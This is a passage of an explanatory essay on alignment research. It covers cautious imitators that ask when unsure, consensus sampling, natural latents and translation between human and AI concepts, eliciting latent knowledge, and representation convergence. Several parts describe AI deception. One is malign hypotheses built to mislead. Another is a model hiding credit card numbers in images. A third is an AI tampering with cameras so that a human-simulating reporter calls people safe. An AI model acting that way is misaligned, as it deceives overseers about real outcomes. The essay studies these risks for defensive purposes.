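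Some developers no longer use the penalty. *expo* (2026) says that recent methods for training on checkable tasks treat it mainly as a way to keep training stable, and that one of them, DAPO, removes it. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) names GLM-4.5 and Olmo among the projects that omit it. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) proves that each training update stays close to the current model even without an explicit penalty, and cites work suggesting that the final model stays close to the starting model. But limiting each update doesn't limit the total change, because many small updates can add up to a large one.

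### Asking when unsure

Cohen and colleagues would keep the KL budget but replace the imitator with one from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021). This imitator keeps a set of leading hypotheses about how a person acts and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. Suppose one hypothesis gives action A 90% and action B 10%, while another gives them 60% and 40%. The imitator then takes A with probability 60%, takes B with probability 10%, and asks the person to choose with the remaining 30%.

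If the true description of the person is in the set, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the person would. The imitator's code for any action is then at least as long as a code based on the person, so a budget measured against the imitator is at least as strict as one measured against the person. No finite budget therefore allows an action the person would never take. If an unprecedented event makes the leading hypotheses disagree completely, the AI has to ask.

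The cost is in the number of questions, and it depends heavily on the description language. A hypothesis stays in the set if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all the likelier ones. To keep the truth in the set with high probability, α must be well below w, the prior weight of the true description. The probabilities of asking, each cubed and then added up over all time, have an expected total of at most

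|A| α^(−3) (24/w + 12),

where |A| is the number of possible actions. The AI therefore asks less and less often. But if α is a fixed fraction of w, the bound grows as 1/w^4. Under a simplicity prior, each extra bit in the description of the person halves w and multiplies the bound by 16. Ten extra bits multiply it by about a trillion, and 617 bits by about 10^743.

Setting α also requires an estimate of w, and Cohen, Hutter and Nanda say they can't offer general guidance on estimating it. They note that changing the programming language changes the relative lengths of programs, and that "there are no clear desiderata when choosing a language".

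The bound can be far too pessimistic. In their toy example, an imitator learns to choose restaurants for three clients of a travel agency and starts with 531,441 hypotheses. Over 32,768 steps, about 12,300 of which bring a request, it asked the person an average of about 487 times, and no client left. If the hypotheses start out equally likely, the bound is about 2 × 10^50. Watching the person for a while before the AI acts can also raise the weight of the true hypothesis, but it can't exclude hypotheses that differ from it only in situations that haven't come up.

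In the discussion of *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, a post announcing the method, Christiano described a case in which frequent questions are unavoidable. For each decision, a different wrong hypothesis predicts something other than the right action, so each answer eliminates very few hypotheses. The number of questions then grows like 1/w.

Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, proposed a rule that requires fewer questions. It assumes that malign hypotheses, which would deliberately mislead the AI, have a total weight of at most m. When choosing between two actions, the AI asks a question only if the total weights of the hypotheses supporting each action differ by m or less. In the simplest case, this takes roughly log(1/m) + m/w questions.

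The ratio m/w again depends on a difference in description length. Christiano thought there was a significant probability that the ratio is 2^100 or more. Kosoy expected reasonable universal machines to give similar weights, and thought most biases in the prior would affect m and w alike. A bias that lengthens every description equally does cancel out, but one that lengthens the true description by ten bits more than the malign ones can increase the number of questions about a thousandfold. Christiano worried that an attacker could exploit any flaw in the prior, including the choice of programming language.

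### Workable substitutes

Nobody knows how to compute this cautious imitator for a large model. Cohen and colleagues suggest that an ensemble of models might be a step towards it, but where a catastrophe is possible, they are reluctant to rely on an ensemble without a strong argument that it covers all the relevant hypotheses.

Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, combine several existing models in a similar way. Suppose at least s of the models are safe, though nobody knows which. The algorithm draws a response from a randomly chosen model and computes the probability that each model gives it. It accepts the response with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest of these probabilities divided by the average of them all. If it rejects R responses in a row, it gives no answer. The risk of an unsafe answer is at most R times the average risk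 of the s safest models.

A test of the algorithm used three image sources, one of which hid a credit card number in its pictures. Picking a source at random would return a hidden number a third of the time. The algorithm never did so on 30 prompts, and its rate of giving no answer fell from 37% with one round to zero with four. It would rarely answer when generating long texts, because even harmless language models may give very different probabilities to the same long text. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) modifies the method so that, after R failed rounds, a coin toss decides whether to give no answer or return one of the rejected responses with the best agreement.

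The guarantee in consensus sampling needs no reference machine, because it uses the probabilities of actual models. But it assumes that enough of those models are safe in the current situation. Models trained on similar human records may all generalise in the same wrong way to a situation the records don't cover, and their agreement would then be misleading.

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues instead use the predictor to estimate the probability that statements are true, including statements about the effects of actions. Developers use these estimates to check what an agent proposes. The agent then has no imitator's code to exploit. But it could still search for plans that wrongly pass this check, and the predictor's estimates would again depend heavily on its prior in unprecedented situations.

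## Translating between human and AI encodings

A predictor trained on human behaviour is one more description language, and it still has to cover situations people have never faced. Another response to the problem is to write safety criteria using only concepts that any good model of the world must contain. If "poisonous" is such a concept, people and an AI could translate it between their encodings even if they represent the world quite differently.

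### The natural abstraction hypothesis

John Wentworth set out the idea in 2021 in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*. It begins with the physical claim that, for most systems, the information relevant far away is much smaller than a full description. A box of gas contains an enormous number of molecules, but little besides its temperature and pressure matters to someone across the room. Wentworth holds that such summaries are the concepts people typically use, and that a wide variety of minds will learn approximately the same ones.

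A commenter on *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* thought the strong form of the hypothesis was pretty much false. Languages, cultures and academic fields arrive at different abstractions even though all people have nearly the same kind of brain, and an AI's design will differ from a brain far more than one brain differs from another. This is good evidence against all minds sharing one vocabulary, but weaker evidence against the possibility of translation, since people can usually explain a foreign concept in a few sentences of their own language.

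### Mediation and redundancy

Wentworth and Lorell (2025) prove a theorem about translation in *Natural Latents*. Alice and Bob each have a probabilistic model of the same two parts of the world, X1 and X2. Each model explains how the parts are related using a latent, a variable that the agent doesn't observe directly. Alice wants to know when she can be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever latent Bob has chosen.

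The theorem uses two conditions:

- Mediation: given the latent, X1 and X2 are independent. Everything the two parts have in common goes through the latent.
- Redundancy: X1 alone is enough to work out the latent, and so is X2 alone.

A latent that satisfies both is a natural latent. Wentworth and Lorell's standard example is the temperature of a gas in equilibrium. Two well-separated chunks of the gas have the same temperature, so either chunk reveals it, and once we know it, the molecules in one chunk tell us nearly nothing more about those in the other. (With more than two parts, a weaker kind of redundancy requires only that the latent can still be worked out with any one part missing. With two parts the versions are the same.)

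The proof is short when the conditions hold exactly. Alice's latent A satisfies redundancy, so A = f1(X1) = f2(X2) for some functions f1 and f2. Bob's latent B only has to satisfy mediation, which means that X1 and X2 are independent given any value of B. Then f1(X1) and f2(X2) are also independent given that value. But they are always equal, and two independent variables are always equal only if neither varies. If A could still be 0 or 1 with equal chances, for instance, they would differ half the time. So each value of B leaves only one possible value of A, which makes A a function of B.

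Redundancy is also necessary. Bob could use X1 itself as his latent, because the two parts are trivially independent given X1. He could also use X2. For Alice's latent to be computable from any latent Bob might choose, it must be computable from each part alone.

When the conditions hold only approximately, the theorem gives a bound in bits:

H(A|B) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red.

Here H(A|B) is the average number of bits needed to specify A once we know B. The mediation error ε_med is the information that X1 and X2 share given B. The redundancy error ε_red is the larger of the uncertainties about A that remain after seeing only X1 or only X2.

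If the old and new physics make the same predictions about two chunks of gas, the temperature is still computable from whatever the new theory uses to explain them. This addresses the worry that an impact penalty defined on atoms becomes meaningless when the AI decides the world is made of something else.

### A coin flipped 2,000 times

Wentworth and Lorell work through an example in which Carol has a coin of unknown bias, with every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. The parts are two batches of 1,000 flips. Carol notes whether heads or tails came up more often in the first batch before starting the second.

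Given the bias, the batches are independent, so the bias satisfies mediation exactly. The majority result satisfies redundancy approximately, because the second batch nearly always has the same majority as the first. The two majorities could easily differ only if the bias is within about 0.03 of one half, which has a prior probability of about 6%. The redundancy error, calculated exactly, is 0.058 bits. By the theorem, anyone who knows the bias can work out Carol's majority result with at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty.

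The reverse translation fails. The majority result doesn't tell Bob whether the coin lands heads 60% or 90% of the time, so it leaves much of what the batches have in common unexplained. Carol could record more detail, such as which tenth of the range from 0 to 1 contains the first batch's share of heads. The same model gives approximate errors for both choices:

| Carol's latent | Redundancy error (bits) | Mediation error (bits) |
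|---|---|---|
| Whether heads or tails came up more often | 0.058 | 2.9 |
| Which tenth contains the share of heads | 0.44 | 1.0 |

The batches share about 3.9 bits of information in total. A finer record captures more of this information, but it also has more boundaries at which the batches can give different results. No level of detail makes both the missed information and the mismatch between batches negligible, so this coin has no very good natural latent.

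The result is much cleaner if the coin comes from one of two moulds, one whose coins land heads 20% of the time and one whose coins land heads 80% of the time. We can then identify the mould from either batch with near certainty, and the mould explains everything the batches share. Natural latents are most useful where things fall into distinct kinds. But a safety criterion often has to set a threshold on a continuous range, such as how much of a toxin is too much.

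### How much error the theorem tolerates

Alice's latent may contain private noise, which Bob can't translate. If she represents the temperature together with the result of a private coin toss, no function of Bob's model will recover the toss. A looser definition of natural latents, called stochastic, allows such noise. *$500 Bounty Problem* offered a prize for settling whether a stochastic natural latent with small errors always implies a noise-free one with errors not much larger. A proof with an error factor of 9 turned out to be invalid.

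*Redux Stochastic Natural Latent Implies Deterministic* (Lorell, August 2026) announces a new proof that whenever a stochastic latent exists, a noise-free one also exists with at most 1,771 times its total error. Lorell produced the proof with the help of language models and checked it in the proof language Lean. Others soon reduced the factor to 96, and a separate result shows that it can't be below 1.948.

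The size of this factor matters for safety. If a stochastic latent has a total error of 0.01 bits, the factor of 1,771 allows an error of almost 18 bits, and the improved factor of 96 allows 0.96 bits. A yes-or-no concept such as "safe" contains at most one bit, so even the improved bound guarantees almost nothing about it. A factor near 2 would keep the error to about 0.02 bits.

Another premise is that Alice and Bob make exactly the same predictions about the two parts. Near agreement isn't always enough. Suppose both parts are empty 99.9% of the time and otherwise each contains a million-bit file. In Alice's model, the two files are identical random strings, while in Bob's they are unrelated. The probabilities that the two models assign to any event differ by at most about 0.001. But Alice's latent is the content of the shared file, while Bob needs only a latent for whether files are present.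 Given Bob's latent, Alice's still takes 1,000 bits on average to describe.

This limits what the theorem implies about an AI that predicts better than people do. In the discussion of *Natural Latents*, one commenter hoped that if a superintelligence were only slightly better than people at predicting some part of the world, there would have to be an approximate mapping between its latents and ours. The reply was that the theorem isn't always robust to approximate agreement, although a version based on description length is. Another commenter noted that people often care about things typical sensors don't reveal, which would violate redundancy. One of the paper's two authors added that anyone who tries to apply the results directly to language models is probably "very deeply confused".

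### Who divides the world into parts?

Alice and Bob must also agree on what X1 and X2 are, but the encoding within each part makes no difference. Suppose one part contains a variable for whether a lamp is on and another for whether a door is open. Replacing the door variable with one for whether exactly one of those two things is true changes nothing, because anything computable from the old variables is computable from the new ones. So the recoding that could turn one changed variable into a billion has no effect here, as long as it only combines variables within the same part.

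A recoding that moves information between parts can change the natural latent completely. Suppose the world consists of three independent bits: whether a room is hot, whether light A is on and whether light B is on. Two files together record all three, and one bit appears in both files:

| First file | Second file | Natural latent |
|---|---|---|
| Hot, light A | Hot, light B | Whether the room is hot |
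| Hot, light A | Light A, light B | Whether light A is on |
| Hot, light B | Light A, light B | Whether light B is on |

All the pairs of files contain the same information about the world, and a few lines of code convert any pair into any other. By the invariance theorem, switching pairs would therefore change description length by at most a tiny amount. But it changes which concept every good model must contain, from the temperature to a light.

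The number of parts matters too. If Carol treats every flip as a separate part, redundancy fails because a single flip gives little information about the bias. Wentworth and Lorell recommend grouping observations into large chunks for this reason.

The natural way to choose parts is by separation in space or time, which is how Wentworth and Lorell usually picture them, though their mathematics doesn't require it. Physics supports that choice, much as it supported smoothing a picture of a coffee cup over neighbouring particles, but it doesn't fully determine the parts. In the poisoned burrito example, if the parts are two pieces of one burrito, either piece reveals which toxin is in it, and nothing groups ricin with botulinum toxin. If the parts are instead the health of two people who ate from the same batch, each person's health reveals whether the batch was harmful, and once that is known,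 one person's health gives little more information about the other's. "Harmful to eat" is then close to a natural latent, because the designer chose people's health as the parts.

### Two agents with different programming languages

*A Solomonoff Inductor Walks Into a Bar* adapts the theorem to description length. In its example, a customer in a foreign bar points to an unfamiliar drink, asks for "one of those", and gets what they expected. The customer and bartender each find the shortest description of what they see. The puzzle is how they come to share a category after one or two examples.

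Let x1, …, xn be the drinks in the bar. Each agent looks for a string Λ that describes a kind of drink, together with strings φ1, …, φn for the details of each glass, so that the machine prints xi when given Λ and φi. Mediation now means that Λ and all the φ strings together are within ε bits of the shortest such description of all the drinks. Redundancy means that for each drink, Λ and some string of details are within ε′ bits of the shortest description of that drink alone. Λ then contains all the structure that the drinks share and nothing else. If the customer's Λ and the bartender's Λ′ both satisfy the conditions, then

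K(Λ′|Λ) ≤ O(ε + ε′ + log K(x)),

where K(Λ′|Λ) is the length of the shortest program that computes Λ′ from Λ, and x stands for the data. The same bound holds in the other direction. If there are several kinds of drink, and drinks of different kinds share no structure, there is only one way to sort them.

The argument assumes that both agents use the same reference machine. A footnote allows different machines if the bits needed to simulate one on the other count as part of the errors, which brings the translation constant back. For the lambda calculus and combinatory logic, this can add hundreds of bits to the bound. The guarantee is therefore empty for simple concepts. If Λ′ is only 300 bits long, a program can print it without using Λ, so a bound of 700 bits doesn't show that the agents share anything. The guarantee is still useful for rich concepts, because a few hundred bits of error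 hardly matter if the drinks share 100,000 bits of structure.

The post also assumes that both agents already divide the scene into individual drinks, which it calls its "most egregious simplification". A commenter noted that the post doesn't prove that any such latents exist, though applying one complex program to many random strings would probably produce one. The commenter also saw a connection with sophistication, and thought that real categories depend partly on values, since agents pay more attention to features that affect their decisions. Two agents with different aims could therefore find it useful to sort the same drinks differently.

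### Many concepts at once

A natural latent is a single variable, but a useful model of the world has many overlapping concepts. Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation covers models with many latents. *A Summary of Condensation and Its Relation to Natural Latents* (2026) explains that each latent is labelled with the observations it helps to produce. A model scores well if, for every set of observations, the latents that contribute to the set contain hardly more information than the set itself. For example, 36 points on a page might fall into four clusters, which form two groups. A good model has a latent for the centre of each cluster and one for the centre of each group.

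If two models both score perfectly, each latent in one is a function of the corresponding latent in the other and the latents above it in the hierarchy. The natural latent theorem is the special case with only one shared latent.

Translation is messier when concepts have no sharp boundaries. *Research Directions in Condensation* (2026) discusses a random walk, which moves up or down by one at random at each step. One model might use the position after 500 steps as its main latent, then the positions at 250 and 750, and so on. Another might use the positions at 400 and 600. Both explain the walk equally well, but no latent in one corresponds exactly to a latent in the other. The position at step 500 has a standard deviation of about 22, which falls to about 7 once we know the positions at 400 and 600. If the second model also has latents for steps 495 and 505, it falls to under 2. So each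 concept in one model corresponds to a small group of concepts in the other. If a safety criterion limits how many concepts a plan may affect, the same plan could then pass under one model and fail under the other, even though the models are equally good.

### A translation that exists but is hard to find

An exact translation can exist but take too long to compute to be useful in practice. Suppose both halves of a torn ticket carry the same random 256-bit serial number. Alice's latent is the number itself. Bob's is a scrambled version, produced by a one-to-one function that is easy to compute but hard to reverse. Bob's latent determines Alice's exactly, and a short program can translate it by trying every serial number until one scrambles to Bob's value, but this can take up to 2^256 attempts. The theorem guarantees that a translating function exists, and the version with description lengths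 adds that a short program computes it, but neither limits the running time.

The theorem also provides no method for finding the translation inside a trained network. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) calls a closely related problem eliciting latent knowledge, and describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

ARC's *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021) considers a network that predicts what cameras will show after a sequence of actions. Some actions tamper with the cameras, so that the video shows happy people whatever is happening. The network may represent the tampering internally, because the tampering affects the video it has to predict. Developers would like to train a second component, the reporter, to read the network's internal state and answer questions such as "Are the people safe?" They can train it only on cases where they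 know the answer.

Two very different reporters would perform perfectly in this training. The direct translator finds what the network's state implies about the people and reports it. The human simulator works out what a person watching the predicted video would believe and reports that. The two give the same answers whenever the person would be right. But when an action fools the cameras, the human simulator reports that everyone is safe.

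A preference for simple reporters may select the wrong one. The direct translator has to connect human concepts to whatever encoding the network uses, which could become more complicated as the network improves. The human simulator needs only the predicted video, which the network already produces, and a model of how people interpret videos. If the simulator is only 50 bits shorter, switching to another ordinary language might make the translator the shorter one, but few such languages would reverse a gap of 100,000 bits. Designing a language in which the direct translator is short would require already knowing the translation, just as building the right human preferences into a language would require already knowing those preferences.

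Developers can add cases where they staged the tampering themselves and so know the true answer. This rules out a reporter that simulates an ordinary viewer, but not one that simulates the better-informed developers, who could still be fooled by tampering they hadn't thought of.

ARC's *ELK prize results* examines proposals for penalising human simulators, including one that would reward reporters whose answers are harder to predict, or vary more with the network's internal state. The counterexample is a reporter that uses the internal state as a random seed to pick a possible world consistent with the video, then describes that world. Its answers vary a great deal but contain none of the network's latent knowledge. If the original human simulator is much simpler and faster than the direct translator, this modified version is too.

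Natural latents could help if what people want to know can be recovered from several parts of the world, but they have to be the right parts. If the parts are two cameras and the AI tampers with both in the same way, the natural latent is the scene the cameras show, not what is actually in the room.

### Do networks learn the same representations?

Whether real systems share concepts is an empirical question. The best-known positive answer is the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. According to the hypothesis, networks' internal representations become more alike as the networks grow more capable, even if some learn from images and others from text. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "already overwhelming", but says there is no consensus on what the representations converge to.

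Part of the trend came from the way researchers measured it. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies two sources of false similarity. First, many measures give unrelated networks a positive score that rises with the number of dimensions in their representations. Second, researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 40-layer networks have 1,600 pairs of layers, so the best match will look good partly by chance. To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the inputs many times, so that a picture of a dog might be paired with a caption about a train, and recalculate the score each time. They count only the similarity above what shuffling produces.

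After this correction, the convergence largely disappeared in measures that compare whole representations, but it remained in measures of which inputs are nearest neighbours. For two networks that represent the same 1,000 inputs, one can list each input's ten nearest neighbours in each network and count how many appear in both lists. The overlap would average about 1% by chance. The lists overlapped more between larger networks, but the distances between inputs did not become more similar.

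In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) found that the agreement extends beyond near neighbours. They connected all the inputs in each network's representation by the shortest possible set of links, called a minimum spanning tree, and counted the links two networks shared. This overlap also survived the correction and generally rose with the networks' capability. When they required the shared links to match in length too, the agreement weakened and the trend flattened.

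The requirement can be extremely strict. Each shared link has weight exp(−|log d1 − log d2|/τ), where d1 and d2 are its lengths in the two networks after rescaling. If the lengths differ by 10%, the link gets a weight of 0.91 at τ = 1 but only 0.00007 at τ = 0.01. At the strictest setting used, τ = 0.0001, even a 0.01% difference reduces the weight to 0.37. Two networks can therefore fail this test and still roughly agree about many distances.

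Networks' agreement on which things are alike is encouraging for safety criteria, since categories depend on that. But a criterion that uses distances, such as partial credit for restoring a state similar to the original, could give different results in two networks even if each item has the same neighbours in both. A partial overlap in neighbours is also much weaker than the function the theorem provides, which maps one latent to another with limited error in bits.

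Similar representations may not serve the same function, either. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) found that information about whether an answer is correct transfers between language models, in that a simple classifier could read it with 66% accuracy. But removing the part of the representation that carried this information changed only 1.5% to 5.5% of the models' predictions. The researchers also argue that hard problems can make representations more alike merely because the models spread their attention thinly over the whole input.

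*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects that similarity scores can't determine what a representation is about. If two networks respond to dogs, and also to foxes at dusk, their similarity score will be the same whether the shared concept is "dog" or "dog, or fox at dusk". This is close to the problem of green and grue. Similarity between networks also doesn't show that every mind would converge, since nearly all the networks tested learned from photographs, text and code that people made. This may not matter much for translating between people and today's AI systems, but it matters more for an AI that learns mainly from its own experiments.

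### Features that depend on the random seed

To read a network's concepts, researchers often use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to express each internal state as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. If those features were the network's own concepts, two autoencoders trained on the same network should find the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. When the autoencoders had dictionaries of 131,000 features for one part of the language model Llama 3 8B, they shared only 30% of their features. Paulo and Belrose conclude that the features are a useful way to divide up the network's states, not a complete list of what the network uses.

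The 30% figure overstates the disagreement. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) estimated the probability that a feature similar to a given one would appear in an independent run. The stable features carried most of the information needed to reconstruct the network's states and predict its output. The unstable ones had little individual effect and mostly responded to rare surface patterns in the text. In an artificial example where the researchers knew the true features, the autoencoders reliably found the space that a group of features spans, but the axes within it differed each time.

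The choice of axes can still affect a verdict. A state that lies exactly along one axis counts as one active feature, but if the axes are rotated by 45 degrees, the same state counts as two. A rule that limits the number of active features would then depend on the random seed, while a rule about the space as a whole would not.

### Teaching machine concepts to grandmasters

Translation can also go from machine to human. Lisa Schut and colleagues (2023) looked for concepts in AlphaZero, a system that learned chess by playing against itself and so never saw human games. They kept concepts that another network could learn from examples and that were unusual in human play. Four top grandmasters tried to solve positions illustrating these concepts and then studied AlphaZero's moves. All four did better when they then tried new positions.

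This is some evidence that people can learn concepts from a machine that didn't learn them from people, though four players are too few to show how reliably. The researchers selected the concepts for being teachable, so the result is little evidence about the ones they discarded. The grandmasters also learned from examples rather than a definition, so nobody could check whether they had learned AlphaZero's concept or a simpler one that gave the same moves in the positions they saw.
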